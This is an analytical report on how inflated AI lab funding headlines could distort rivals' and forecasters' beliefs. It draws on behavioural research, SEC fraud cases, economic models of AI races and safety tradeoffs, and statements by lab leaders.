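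A company may be more comfortable saying "up to" than lying outright. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, participants preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially when they could tell part of the truth. They disliked both deceiving others and looking deceptive. But a company that says "up to $100 billion" has told the truth, and it is often a journalist or reader who drops the qualifier.

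#### The pull of the first number

Even readers who know about the qualifiers may not adjust enough, because of a bias called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

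Starting figures can sway experts too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1987 that experienced estate agents valued the same house more highly when its listing price was higher, even after visiting it. A forecaster who starts from the headline figure of $122 billion and makes a deduction for uncertain promises could similarly subtract too little. The experiment did not use funding figures, however, and a forecaster can avoid the problem by adding up confirmed payments instead.

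### Does publicity help startups raise money?

Research on press releases suggests that boasting helps some AI startups and hurts others. EIX's *Hype* (2025) summarizes a study of 302 AI startups that raised 880 venture capital rounds between 2011 and 2023. The researchers collected nearly 20,000 press releases from the year before each round. They used software to count words such as "revolutionary" and detect hyperbole, then compared the level of hype with the valuation.

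Startups that used low to moderate amounts of hype received higher valuations, but beyond a certain point, more hype went with lower valuations. This pattern changed when a startup's revenue was growing, media attention to AI was high, other AI companies were being acquired, or the startup had consistently presented itself as an AI company. When all these conditions held, even extreme hype went with a higher valuation.

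Most of those conditions describe the leading labs in 2026, which may help explain why grand claims have not put investors off. But the study measures enthusiastic language, not exaggerated sums. EIX gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much hype is too much or how much a startup gains from the right amount. Causation may also run the other way, since founders who expect a high valuation have more reason to sound confident. The sample includes only completed rounds, so it can't show how often hype drove investors away.

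A much larger study, *Startup Press Releases* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found that the strongest startups often issue no press releases. It matched 34,302 US startups with 43,636 press releases from 2004 to 2022. Only about a fifth of the startups had issued any. Those that had were 7% less likely to raise another round, and when they raised one, their valuation had grown about 20% less since the previous round.

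Li and colleagues think startups stay quiet because of their existing investors. If a startup is doing well, its investors want to fund the next round themselves and would rather not attract competitors. A startup looks for publicity when those investors have lost interest or run out of money. Consistent with this, startups were 45% more likely to issue press releases after a patent office had rejected one of their applications, and 16% more likely when another company had used up their lead investor's money.

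Each additional percentage point of emotional words in a release was also associated with a 2.78% lower return in the next round, while more numbers were associated with higher returns. Investors seem to notice when a startup has little to report.

These results don't show that announcing new funding does harm. Li and colleagues excluded releases about fundraising, roughly 9% of the total, because a startup usually issues them after it has succeeded. Their explanation also fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, since no small group of existing investors could fund a $100 billion round, so the labs have to attract new ones.

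The two studies are compatible. The startups in EIX's AI study issued an average of about 66 press releases, ten times the average for startups in the larger study that issued any. The AI study therefore compares companies that were already seeking publicity and offers little evidence about those that weren't.

### What US law punishes

Private companies in the United States don't have to publish regular accounts, but it is illegal for them to lie to people who buy their shares. The most important antifraud provisions are Section 17(a) of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act. Both apply to startups. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues describe in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* how the SEC extended its campaign against false AI claims to private companies in 2024, starting with the recruitment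 startup Joonko.

Most such cases concern a company's technology or revenue. In July 2025, for example, the SEC charged the founder of CaaStle, a clothing rental technology company, with using false financial statements to raise more than $250 million (SEC, *Christine Hunsicker*, 2025).

In December 2025 the SEC (2025) alleged that the founder of Curastory, a small advertising company, had invented funding. She allegedly told a prospective investor that another firm would put in $1 million, even after that firm had declined. She also allegedly forged the prospective investor's signature on a term sheet, which sets out the main terms of an investment, a minute after signing for her own company. According to the complaint, an existing investor saw the document and wired $150,000.

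The SEC argued that the false commitments in the Curastory case mattered to investors, partly because a large commitment suggests that someone else has examined the company's pitch and liked it. By this reasoning, a lab that invented a commitment could break the law without misstating its own cash. Curastory and its founder settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the founder agreed to a $125,000 penalty and a ten-year ban from running a public company, according to the SEC's *Tiffany Kelly and Curastory Inc* (2025).

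A case from August 2026 involved wording closer to the ambiguous language of AI funding. The SEC (2026) accused GenesisAI, a startup that ran a marketplace for AI tools, of misleading more than 4,000 investors. The company had advertised "over 25 partnerships" when it had only non-binding memoranda. Its chief executive had also raised its stated valuation from $7.5 million to $204 million without independent support. The company earned about $8,000 in the year it claimed the higher valuation.

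The SEC alleged that GenesisAI was negligent, not that it lied on purpose, and negligence is enough under one part of Section 17(a). The SEC also objected to a forecast of $250 million in revenue, even though GenesisAI had called it "not guaranteed." The words "up to" might therefore give little protection to a lab that announced a huge sum without any serious plan behind it. Nvidia's announcement was much easier to defend, because the company had a real letter of intent and described it as one.

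The penalties were modest. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about $109,000 including interest, or about 2% of the $5.3 million the company had raised. Founders may worry more about criminal charges like those prosecutors brought against the heads of Joonko and the shopping startup Nate.

These laws protect people who buy or sell securities. A rival lab that speeds up its work after misreading a headline usually hasn't bought any, so it has no claim, and the same is true of a government official. The laws help rival labs and officials only indirectly, because labs have to be careful about what they tell investors, who often read the same announcements.

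### Investors and lenders who check

Listed companies have to tell their shareholders about large commitments, and their filings made many terms of OpenAI's 2026 round public. But these filings can omit details, as Amazon's and Nvidia's did, and may appear weeks or months after the announcement.

A prospectus reveals more, and Custer notes that a false figure in a US filing could derail the listing. A lab that expects to go public soon therefore has more reason to announce sums it can later reconcile with its accounts than one that plans to stay private for years.

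Investors in the next round may check sooner. VentureBeat reported that the true size of Chinese rounds often came out when new investors examined a startup's records. In the Curastory case, the investor who had been promised a $1 million partner cut its valuation of the startup by about half after learning the truth and never invested. Nate's founder claimed that AI completed customers' purchases when people were doing much of the work. After a news report exposed this in June 2022, the company failed to raise its next round and went out of business within eight months (Nisli, 2026).

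Lyu and Shen found that venture firms that had backed a fraudulent startup screened and monitored companies more closely afterwards. They also invested less in the same industry, which hurt honest startups. The firms' own investors gave them less money, so venture firms have a reason to look for fraud before it is exposed. But an investor who asks too many questions may lose its place in a popular round, so scrutiny is probably weakest for the labs with the most eager investors.

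Lenders have different incentives, since they gain little if a company does very well and can lose the whole loan if it fails. The lenders financing OpenAI's Ohio campus got Nvidia to guarantee much of the buildings' value despite OpenAI's $122 billion round. Lenders don't always catch fraud, though. The SEC alleged that Curastory's founder used the forged term sheet to persuade her bank to allow an overdraft when she could not meet payroll.

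### Why a lab may prefer a small number

A strong company may not need to impress investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) extends reasoning like Stein's to companies whose value has suddenly fallen. In its model, companies with only temporary problems cut investment to raise their profits and show that they are sound. The strongest companies don't need to do this, because investors already have other evidence of their strength. Similarly, a lab with fast-growing revenue could leave a large contingent commitment out of its headline funding figure without looking poorly funded.

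Suppliers and recruits may also ask for more from a lab that seems rich, and regulators may look more closely at its deals. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have announced much larger deals since then, so fear of regulators has evidently not outweighed the advantages of announcing large figures.

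A lab may also want to look efficient. OpenAI's reduced spending target, for example, probably suited investors better than chip makers. When both groups see the same spending figure, a lab has some reason to make it accurate. Funding totals lack this safeguard because nearly everyone a lab wants to impress would rather hear that it has raised a lot of money.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous partly for the low training cost it reported. *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (Gu, Guan and colleagues) describes it as long known for avoiding outside fundraising, and for years it relied on money from its founder's hedge fund. A forecaster who ranked labs by their announced rounds would have put DeepSeek near the bottom. Dividing every lab's total by three to correct for inflated figures would not have changed that ranking.

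## How would overestimating a rival's money change a race?

A lab that overestimates a rival's money may work faster and cut corners on safety, or it may scale back because it thinks it can't win. Economic models of races allow both responses. Which one makes sense depends largely on whether the lab thought it was ahead, level or behind before it saw the inflated figure, and on how much it would mind losing.

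### Speeding up or giving up

Economists often treat a race as a contest in which each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, a model that goes back to a 1980 paper by Gordon Tullock. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1, which neither lab gets back. If a lab puts in effort x and its rival puts in e, the lab's expected gain is

100 × x / (x + e) − x

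The first part is the prize multiplied by the lab's chance of winning, and the second is the cost of its effort. The lab should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected prize by only 1, which happens when

x = 10√e − e

| Effort the lab expects from its rival | Lab's best effort | Chance of winning it expects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

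A lab that expects its rival to put in an effort of 4 can stay well ahead with 16. If a funding headline leads it to expect 25, it raises its own effort to 25, because extra effort changes the odds most in a close race. But if the headline raises its estimate from 25 to 64, the lab cuts its effort back to 16, which economists call the discouragement effect. A lab that expects 100 or more does best by giving up.

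An inflated figure can therefore speed up a lab that thought it was ahead and slow down one that thought the race was even. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in races with several stages, where competitors try hardest when they are close together.

A rival with a large funding total is more likely to make a large effort if its investors ask for less in return, because each unit of effort then costs it less. Suppose a unit costs the rival a quarter of what it costs the lab. When each responds as well as it can to the other, the rival puts in 64 units and the lab 16, as in the third row of the table.

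In this contest, a lab can profit by exaggerating how much it will put in to a rival with the same costs. If neither lab exaggerates, each puts in 25 and expects to gain 25. Suppose one convinces the other that it will put in 64, so the other cuts its effort to 16. The bluffing lab can then put in only 24, win 60% of the time and expect to gain 36. The race also slows down, since total effort falls from 50 to 40.

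A weaker lab can hurt itself by exaggerating its funding. Suppose each unit of effort costs it four times as much as it costs a stronger lab, so the weaker lab puts in 4 units and the stronger lab puts in 16. If the weaker lab exaggerates just enough to look equal, the stronger lab raises its effort to 25, and the weaker lab can no longer compete at a profit. The stronger lab would drop below 16 only if it expected the weaker lab to put in more than 64.

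### Cutting safety to keep up

Tullock's contest doesn't include accidents, so it can't show what happens to safety. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI, and the same reasoning can apply to labs. Each competitor starts with a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If it wins, s is the chance that the technology works without causing a disaster that affects everyone.

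In the model, a lab's money contributes to its capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability in a closely related model as how quickly a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. A lab that believes an inflated funding figure may therefore overestimate its rival's capability.

Safety slows a competitor down, so its performance k is its capability minus s. Its chance of beating a rival is

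1 / (1 + exp(−m × (own k − rival's k)))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. Luck matters a lot when m is low, but a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory when m is high. The last parameter is enmity, which measures how bad it is to lose to a rival whose technology works safely. At full enmity, losing to such a rival is as bad as a disaster, so a lab cares only about its chance of winning safely, which is s multiplied by its chance of winning.

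Suppose decisiveness is 4, enmity is full, and the lab and its rival both have a capability of 1. If the rival chooses a safety level of 0.5, the lab's best choice is also 0.5, and each wins half the time. If the lab wrongly believes that the rival's capability is 1.5, the lab's best choice under that belief falls to about 0.32, and even then it expects to win only 22% of the time.

Because the rival is no stronger than before, the lab actually wins 67% of the time, but with a much more dangerous system. The overall chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 62%. The mistake also hurts the lab, whose chance of winning safely falls from 25% to 21.5%.

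The lab in this example never gives up, however strong the rival seems. As its estimate of the rival rises, its best safety level keeps falling toward 0.25. In Tullock's contest, a discouraged lab saves money by trying less hard, but this lab saves nothing by withdrawing and gets nothing from a rival's safe victory. The numbers depend heavily on enmity. If losing to a safe rival is only half as bad as a disaster, the same mistake lowers the lab's safety level from 0.64 to 0.53.

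*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when countries will use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. Competitors have more room to hold back here. A country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile country that is close behind is willing to take the risk. If that country overestimated the leader and thought it was hopelessly far behind, it might become more careful.

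### When the leader overestimates a weaker rival

The mistake can be especially dangerous when a leading lab makes it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simpler version of the same model, in which the team with the best performance always wins. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

s = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams. A leader with a large lead can afford to be careful because the second team would have to take enormous risks to overtake it.

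Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests how a false belief about a rival would affect safety, though they did not study false beliefs. With full enmity and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If an inflated figure convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, even though it would have won with the higher safety level.

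A mistake by the second team matters less in this version because that team never wins. When luck plays a part, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a reckless team that is behind sometimes wins, so its mistakes become dangerous too.

Lower enmity would again limit the damage. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause," a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Because the winner keeps less, losing is less bad, and firms behave as if their enmity were lower. If the clause halved enmity, the leader that wrongly believed its lead was 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

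### Does accurate information make a race safer?

Overestimating a rival can be harmful, but publishing everyone's true resources may not be a remedy, because accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information."

Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that learn they are almost level cut safety to get ahead, while a team that knows just its own capability takes large risks only if it is low.

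Knowing the other team's capability can sometimes lower the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the value of public information also depends on how decisive the race is. Competitors may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the path becomes clearer.

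Correcting an inflated funding figure could likewise help or hurt. A leader that learns its rival is poorer than it thought has room to be more careful. But a lab that had given up might try again if it learned that the rival it thought was richer had no more money than it did. These models are only a rough guide here, because competitors in them know how uncertain they are and allow for it correctly, while someone who mistakes a contingent commitment for cash is sure of something false.

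#### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of a country racing because it overestimated its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

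The American government thought it was behind and sped up, which fits a race with high enmity better than it fits the discouragement effect. But the overestimate can't explain the whole buildup. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned the truth.

### Will the rival ever stop?

In the models so far, competitors choose once how hard to race or how much safety to give up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study when two firms would stop developing a dangerous technology. Both firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. Going further raises a firm's profits at its rival's expense, but it may cause a disaster that permanently ends all profits. If both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

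The stopping threshold is the point at which going slightly further is no longer worth the risk to a firm, even if its rival stands still. In one version of the model, the threshold is

T = (1 / κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the initial risk of disaster per unit of time and κ is how fast that risk grows. β is how fast the prize grows as a firm's technology improves, and γ is how strongly each firm's share of the prize depends on being ahead. With values from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2), the threshold is about 1.0 if being ahead makes no difference to the shares. If γ is 1, the threshold is about 3.5, so firms take the technology more than three times as far when they compete for the lead.

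If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

#### Slow detection

When a firm needs time to find out that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps going, and the risk of disaster continues. If detection is slow enough, both firms can end up racing forever because each expects the other to keep racing, and a disaster is then certain. They could still both stop if each expected the other to stop.

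In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average while the firms race. Endless racing is self-enforcing only if detection takes more than 15 units on average. Slow detection alone therefore seems unlikely to cause a race to ruin unless the real numbers are very different.

#### Three zones of trust

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. The outcome then depends on how confident each firm is that the other is rational and would stop under the right conditions. The percentages below follow from their formulas, using the same example and an average detection time of 2.

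With low trust, below about 9%, neither firm ever stops, because a firm that stopped would probably fall behind a rival that kept racing. With medium trust, between about 9% and 17%, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, above about 17%, a rational firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to hold out. Two rational firms could still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability of endless racing is at most about 4%.

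Faster detection does not always help firms stop racing. It also means that a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In the example, at a trust level of about 8%, both firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time or less than about 0.6, but not if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3.

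#### Does a war chest look like a refusal to stop?

A large amount of funding might make a rival look like a firm that will never stop. This is an inference, since Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss funding. A poorly funded rival will eventually run out of money even if its leaders never choose to stop, but a lab that believes an inflated figure can't count on that. If the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival would stop fell from 20% to 8%, the lab would move from the high-trust zone to the low-trust zone, where stopping no longer makes sense.

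A large funding figure could also suggest that a rival is less likely to keep racing. A rich lab can afford to pause, while one that is short of cash may need an impressive new model to raise its next round. Spending commitments, such as Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud companies, may be better evidence that a lab will keep going than the money it has raised.

### Hidden progress

A funding total also can't show how far a rival has got with models it hasn't released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies why such secrecy matters. The paper responds to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

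In this second model, firms can pause and start again, and safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Firms are "pacing" if they advance no faster than safety research, and "racing" if they go as fast as they can.

What the firms do depends on two cutoffs for the risk of disaster when they race:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

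Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is now how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk is below the first cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing can be self-enforcing. Above the second cutoff, pacing is self-enforcing but racing at every stage is not.

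If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore lets firms pace themselves at much lower levels of risk, because they give up less growth by doing so.

Now suppose that firms see each other's progress only when they release a model. A firm can then pretend to pace itself while racing in secret, and build up a lead before its rival finds out. When the risk lies between the cutoffs, pacing may last only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal models could shorten this delay. Without such evidence, rivals may try to guess what a lab is doing from its funding announcements, although a lab with $100 billion could be either racing or pacing.

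This model also complicates the earlier conclusion that a leader becomes more dangerous when it overestimates a weaker rival. A leader that paces itself gives up its lead by letting the follower catch up. When the risk lies between the cutoffs, pacing itself can be worthwhile for the leader if the follower is close behind but not if it is far behind. A leader that overestimated the follower might therefore slow down. This result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice* because the follower here can respond by pacing itself too, so the leader gets a safer future in return for its lead.

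### An experiment with a simple AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in this kind of race. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away, 2 or 2.4 a round compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe.

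The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

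The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose it.

The researchers also ran exploratory analyses, which they planned after seeing that their main hypotheses had failed. In these, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. When the researchers used the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher. That result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

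The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But that result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, by contrast, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

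Nobody in the experiment saw a false funding figure. Players had no budgets, and they saw their opponent's true moves, winnings and progress. If people respond to a rival's real progress, they may also respond to progress they wrongly infer from a headline, but the experiment didn't test that. Players also couldn't save money by dropping out, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would give up in the way Tullock's contest predicts. A more direct test would give players a budget, let them quit, and tell some of them, chosen at random, that their rival had far more to spend than it did.

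## Do AI labs and forecasters misread the race because of funding headlines?

AI labs clearly watch how much money their rivals have. There is much less evidence that inflated headlines make them overestimate it, and there is no public case of a lab speeding up, cutting safety work or giving up because it mistook promised funding for money already received. Forecasters have made this mistake, but mainly about how much computing power a particular lab would have and when, not about how fast AI as a whole would advance.

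The race models predict how a lab would act on a false belief, but they don't show whether real labs hold such beliefs. A memo or interview that mentions a rival's resources shows only that a lab noticed them. Showing that the lab overestimated them would require the lab's own estimate from the time and a later, reliable figure. Showing that the mistake mattered would also require evidence of a decision, such as a bigger training run or a shorter safety test, that the lab would not have made with the right number. Labs rarely publish their estimates or reasons, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that none exists.

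### What leaders say about rivals' resources

In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, told its leaders in an email that it would not stay relevant beside Google and its lab DeepMind without far more money. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in the email, which OpenAI later published. OpenAI created a for-profit arm three months later and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July 2019. The email can't have been the main cause, since OpenAI's leaders had discussed such a change since 2017. Musk was comparing OpenAI with a rival whose wealth was real, since Google had large profits and could spend them on DeepMind whenever it liked.

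In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and gave rivals' plans as one reason. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes him as writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier." He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators." But Anthropic had failed to get large data centers in the region banned, and other companies seemed willing to run their biggest training jobs there, on 5 gigawatts of capacity. He wrote that this put Anthropic "at a significant disadvantage."

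Amodei's $100 billion was an estimate of what Gulf investors could spend, not a sum that any rival had announced. The 5 gigawatt figure was closer to being inflated. WIRED took it to refer to a data center that was planned under a US-UAE agreement and was far from finished. But rivals' access to Gulf money and land was a real advantage, and Amodei could worry about it without believing that the data center already existed. The passages WIRED quotes don't mention the $500 billion that OpenAI had announced in January for its Stargate data centers, a much larger and less certain sum.

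In September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion round. This is the best-documented case of a lab changing its policy because of its rivals' funding, though the change affected where Anthropic raised money, not safety or the speed of its research.

By December 2025 Amodei was treating rivals' big numbers as a warning. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, in remarks quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), he described a person who "just likes big numbers" and might "turn the dial too far." He named nobody, but OpenAI had recently put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports his explanation that data centers take one to two years to build, so a lab has to guess its needs well ahead. It loses customers if it buys too little capacity and may go bankrupt if it buys too much.

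Two months later he gave a numerical example of the danger, in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it might reach $1 trillion, and the company could in theory buy that much computing capacity. But if it did and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He preferred to risk turning customers away, and acknowledged that Anthropic was spending less than some competitors.

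A lab that believed a rival's pledge and tried to match it would have done the opposite. Amodei's doubts were also well timed, because CNBC reported OpenAI's lower spending target that same month. But he had reasons to make a rival look reckless, and by November 2026 Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of commitments itself. Anthropic's revenue growth explains that change better than fear of OpenAI's pledges does. Rivals probably played some part, though, since *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* reports that Amodei had also said companies had to take risks to compete with each other.

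Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*). He said Meta would be out of position if superintelligence were possible in three years and the company had planned for five. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. The investor Gavin Baker has claimed that Google's co-founder Larry Page often said inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race, but this account is secondhand.

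Zuckerberg based his argument on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and Pichai based his partly on Google's ability to put spare equipment to other uses. Neither relied on what a rival had raised. They also had less to lose than Amodei. At its 2024 profit, Meta could earn back $200 billion in a little over three years, while a smaller mistake could put Anthropic out of business. Rich parent companies can afford to overreact to a rival's funding headline, so if inflated figures do speed up spending, this is more likely to happen at Meta and Google than at Anthropic.

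### What labs know beyond the headlines

AI labs have better information about their rivals than newspaper readers do, partly because they share suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center built by Musk's xAI, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. xAI therefore knows what a competitor pays for a large part of its capacity. Cloud companies are supposed to keep their customers' plans confidential, but a lab that tries to reserve chips soon learns how many are left.

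Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and large investors usually see documents that the public doesn't. Researchers also change employers often. In July 2025, WIRED reported that two OpenAI researchers were leaving for Meta and that four engineers were joining OpenAI from Tesla, xAI and Meta. Their contracts forbid them to take documents, but anyone who has run experiments on a cluster of chips remembers roughly how big it was.

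Labs also learn about each other from leaks and court testimony. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Since October, rivals have also been able to read Anthropic's prospectus, which covers its strategy as well as its finances. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Competitors may learn more about Anthropic's intentions from that than from any funding total.

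Released models also provide evidence. A lab that limits how much paying customers can use its best model is probably short of chips, however much money it has raised. Labs can also buy research. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of the data center industry based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

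Most of these sources are better evidence of a rival's current capacity than of how much money it could raise next year, so a headline figure is more likely to mislead a lab about the rival's future fundraising.

### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a leaked memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, compared with 1.9 gigawatts of its own. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027.

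The estimate for 2026 soon looked low. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each lab would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic had meanwhile expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and rented Colossus 1. If the outside forecasts are right, OpenAI's estimate was too low, whereas an inflated headline would have made it too high.

However, the memo may not give OpenAI's honest opinion, because OpenAI had good reason to make Anthropic look small. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Mythos.

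OpenAI compared gigawatts rather than dollars, although it had closed its record funding round only about a week earlier. But companies can inflate gigawatts too. OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had identified a little over 8 of them. Kim's source said it could see where another 14 would come from, which leaves about 8 unexplained. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark, but a company can secure capacity on paper years before anyone can train a model on it.

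### How announced money enters forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start with computing power, because models have improved as labs have used more of it. A forecaster can divide a lab's expected spending by the cost of computing to estimate how much computing power the lab will have, then extend a past trend to estimate what its models will be able to do. If the spending figure is too high, both estimates can be too high as well.

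Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's own spending projections in this way. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long the task takes a person. At 50% reliability, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their model,

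future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete. OpenAI's enormous projections delayed the forecast progress because they implied that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. The forecast date for models to complete one-month tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

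Only growth matters in this formula, so if OpenAI exaggerated its spending by the same factor every year, the error would cancel out. But a forecast that combines accurate past spending with inflated projections will overstate growth. Suppose OpenAI spends only half of what it projected for 2030. A forecast that starts from its true spending in 2025 would overstate growth by about 15% a year. Computing power and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so the predicted time horizon for 2030 would be about twice as long as it should be. At the old doubling rate, that is an error of seven months.

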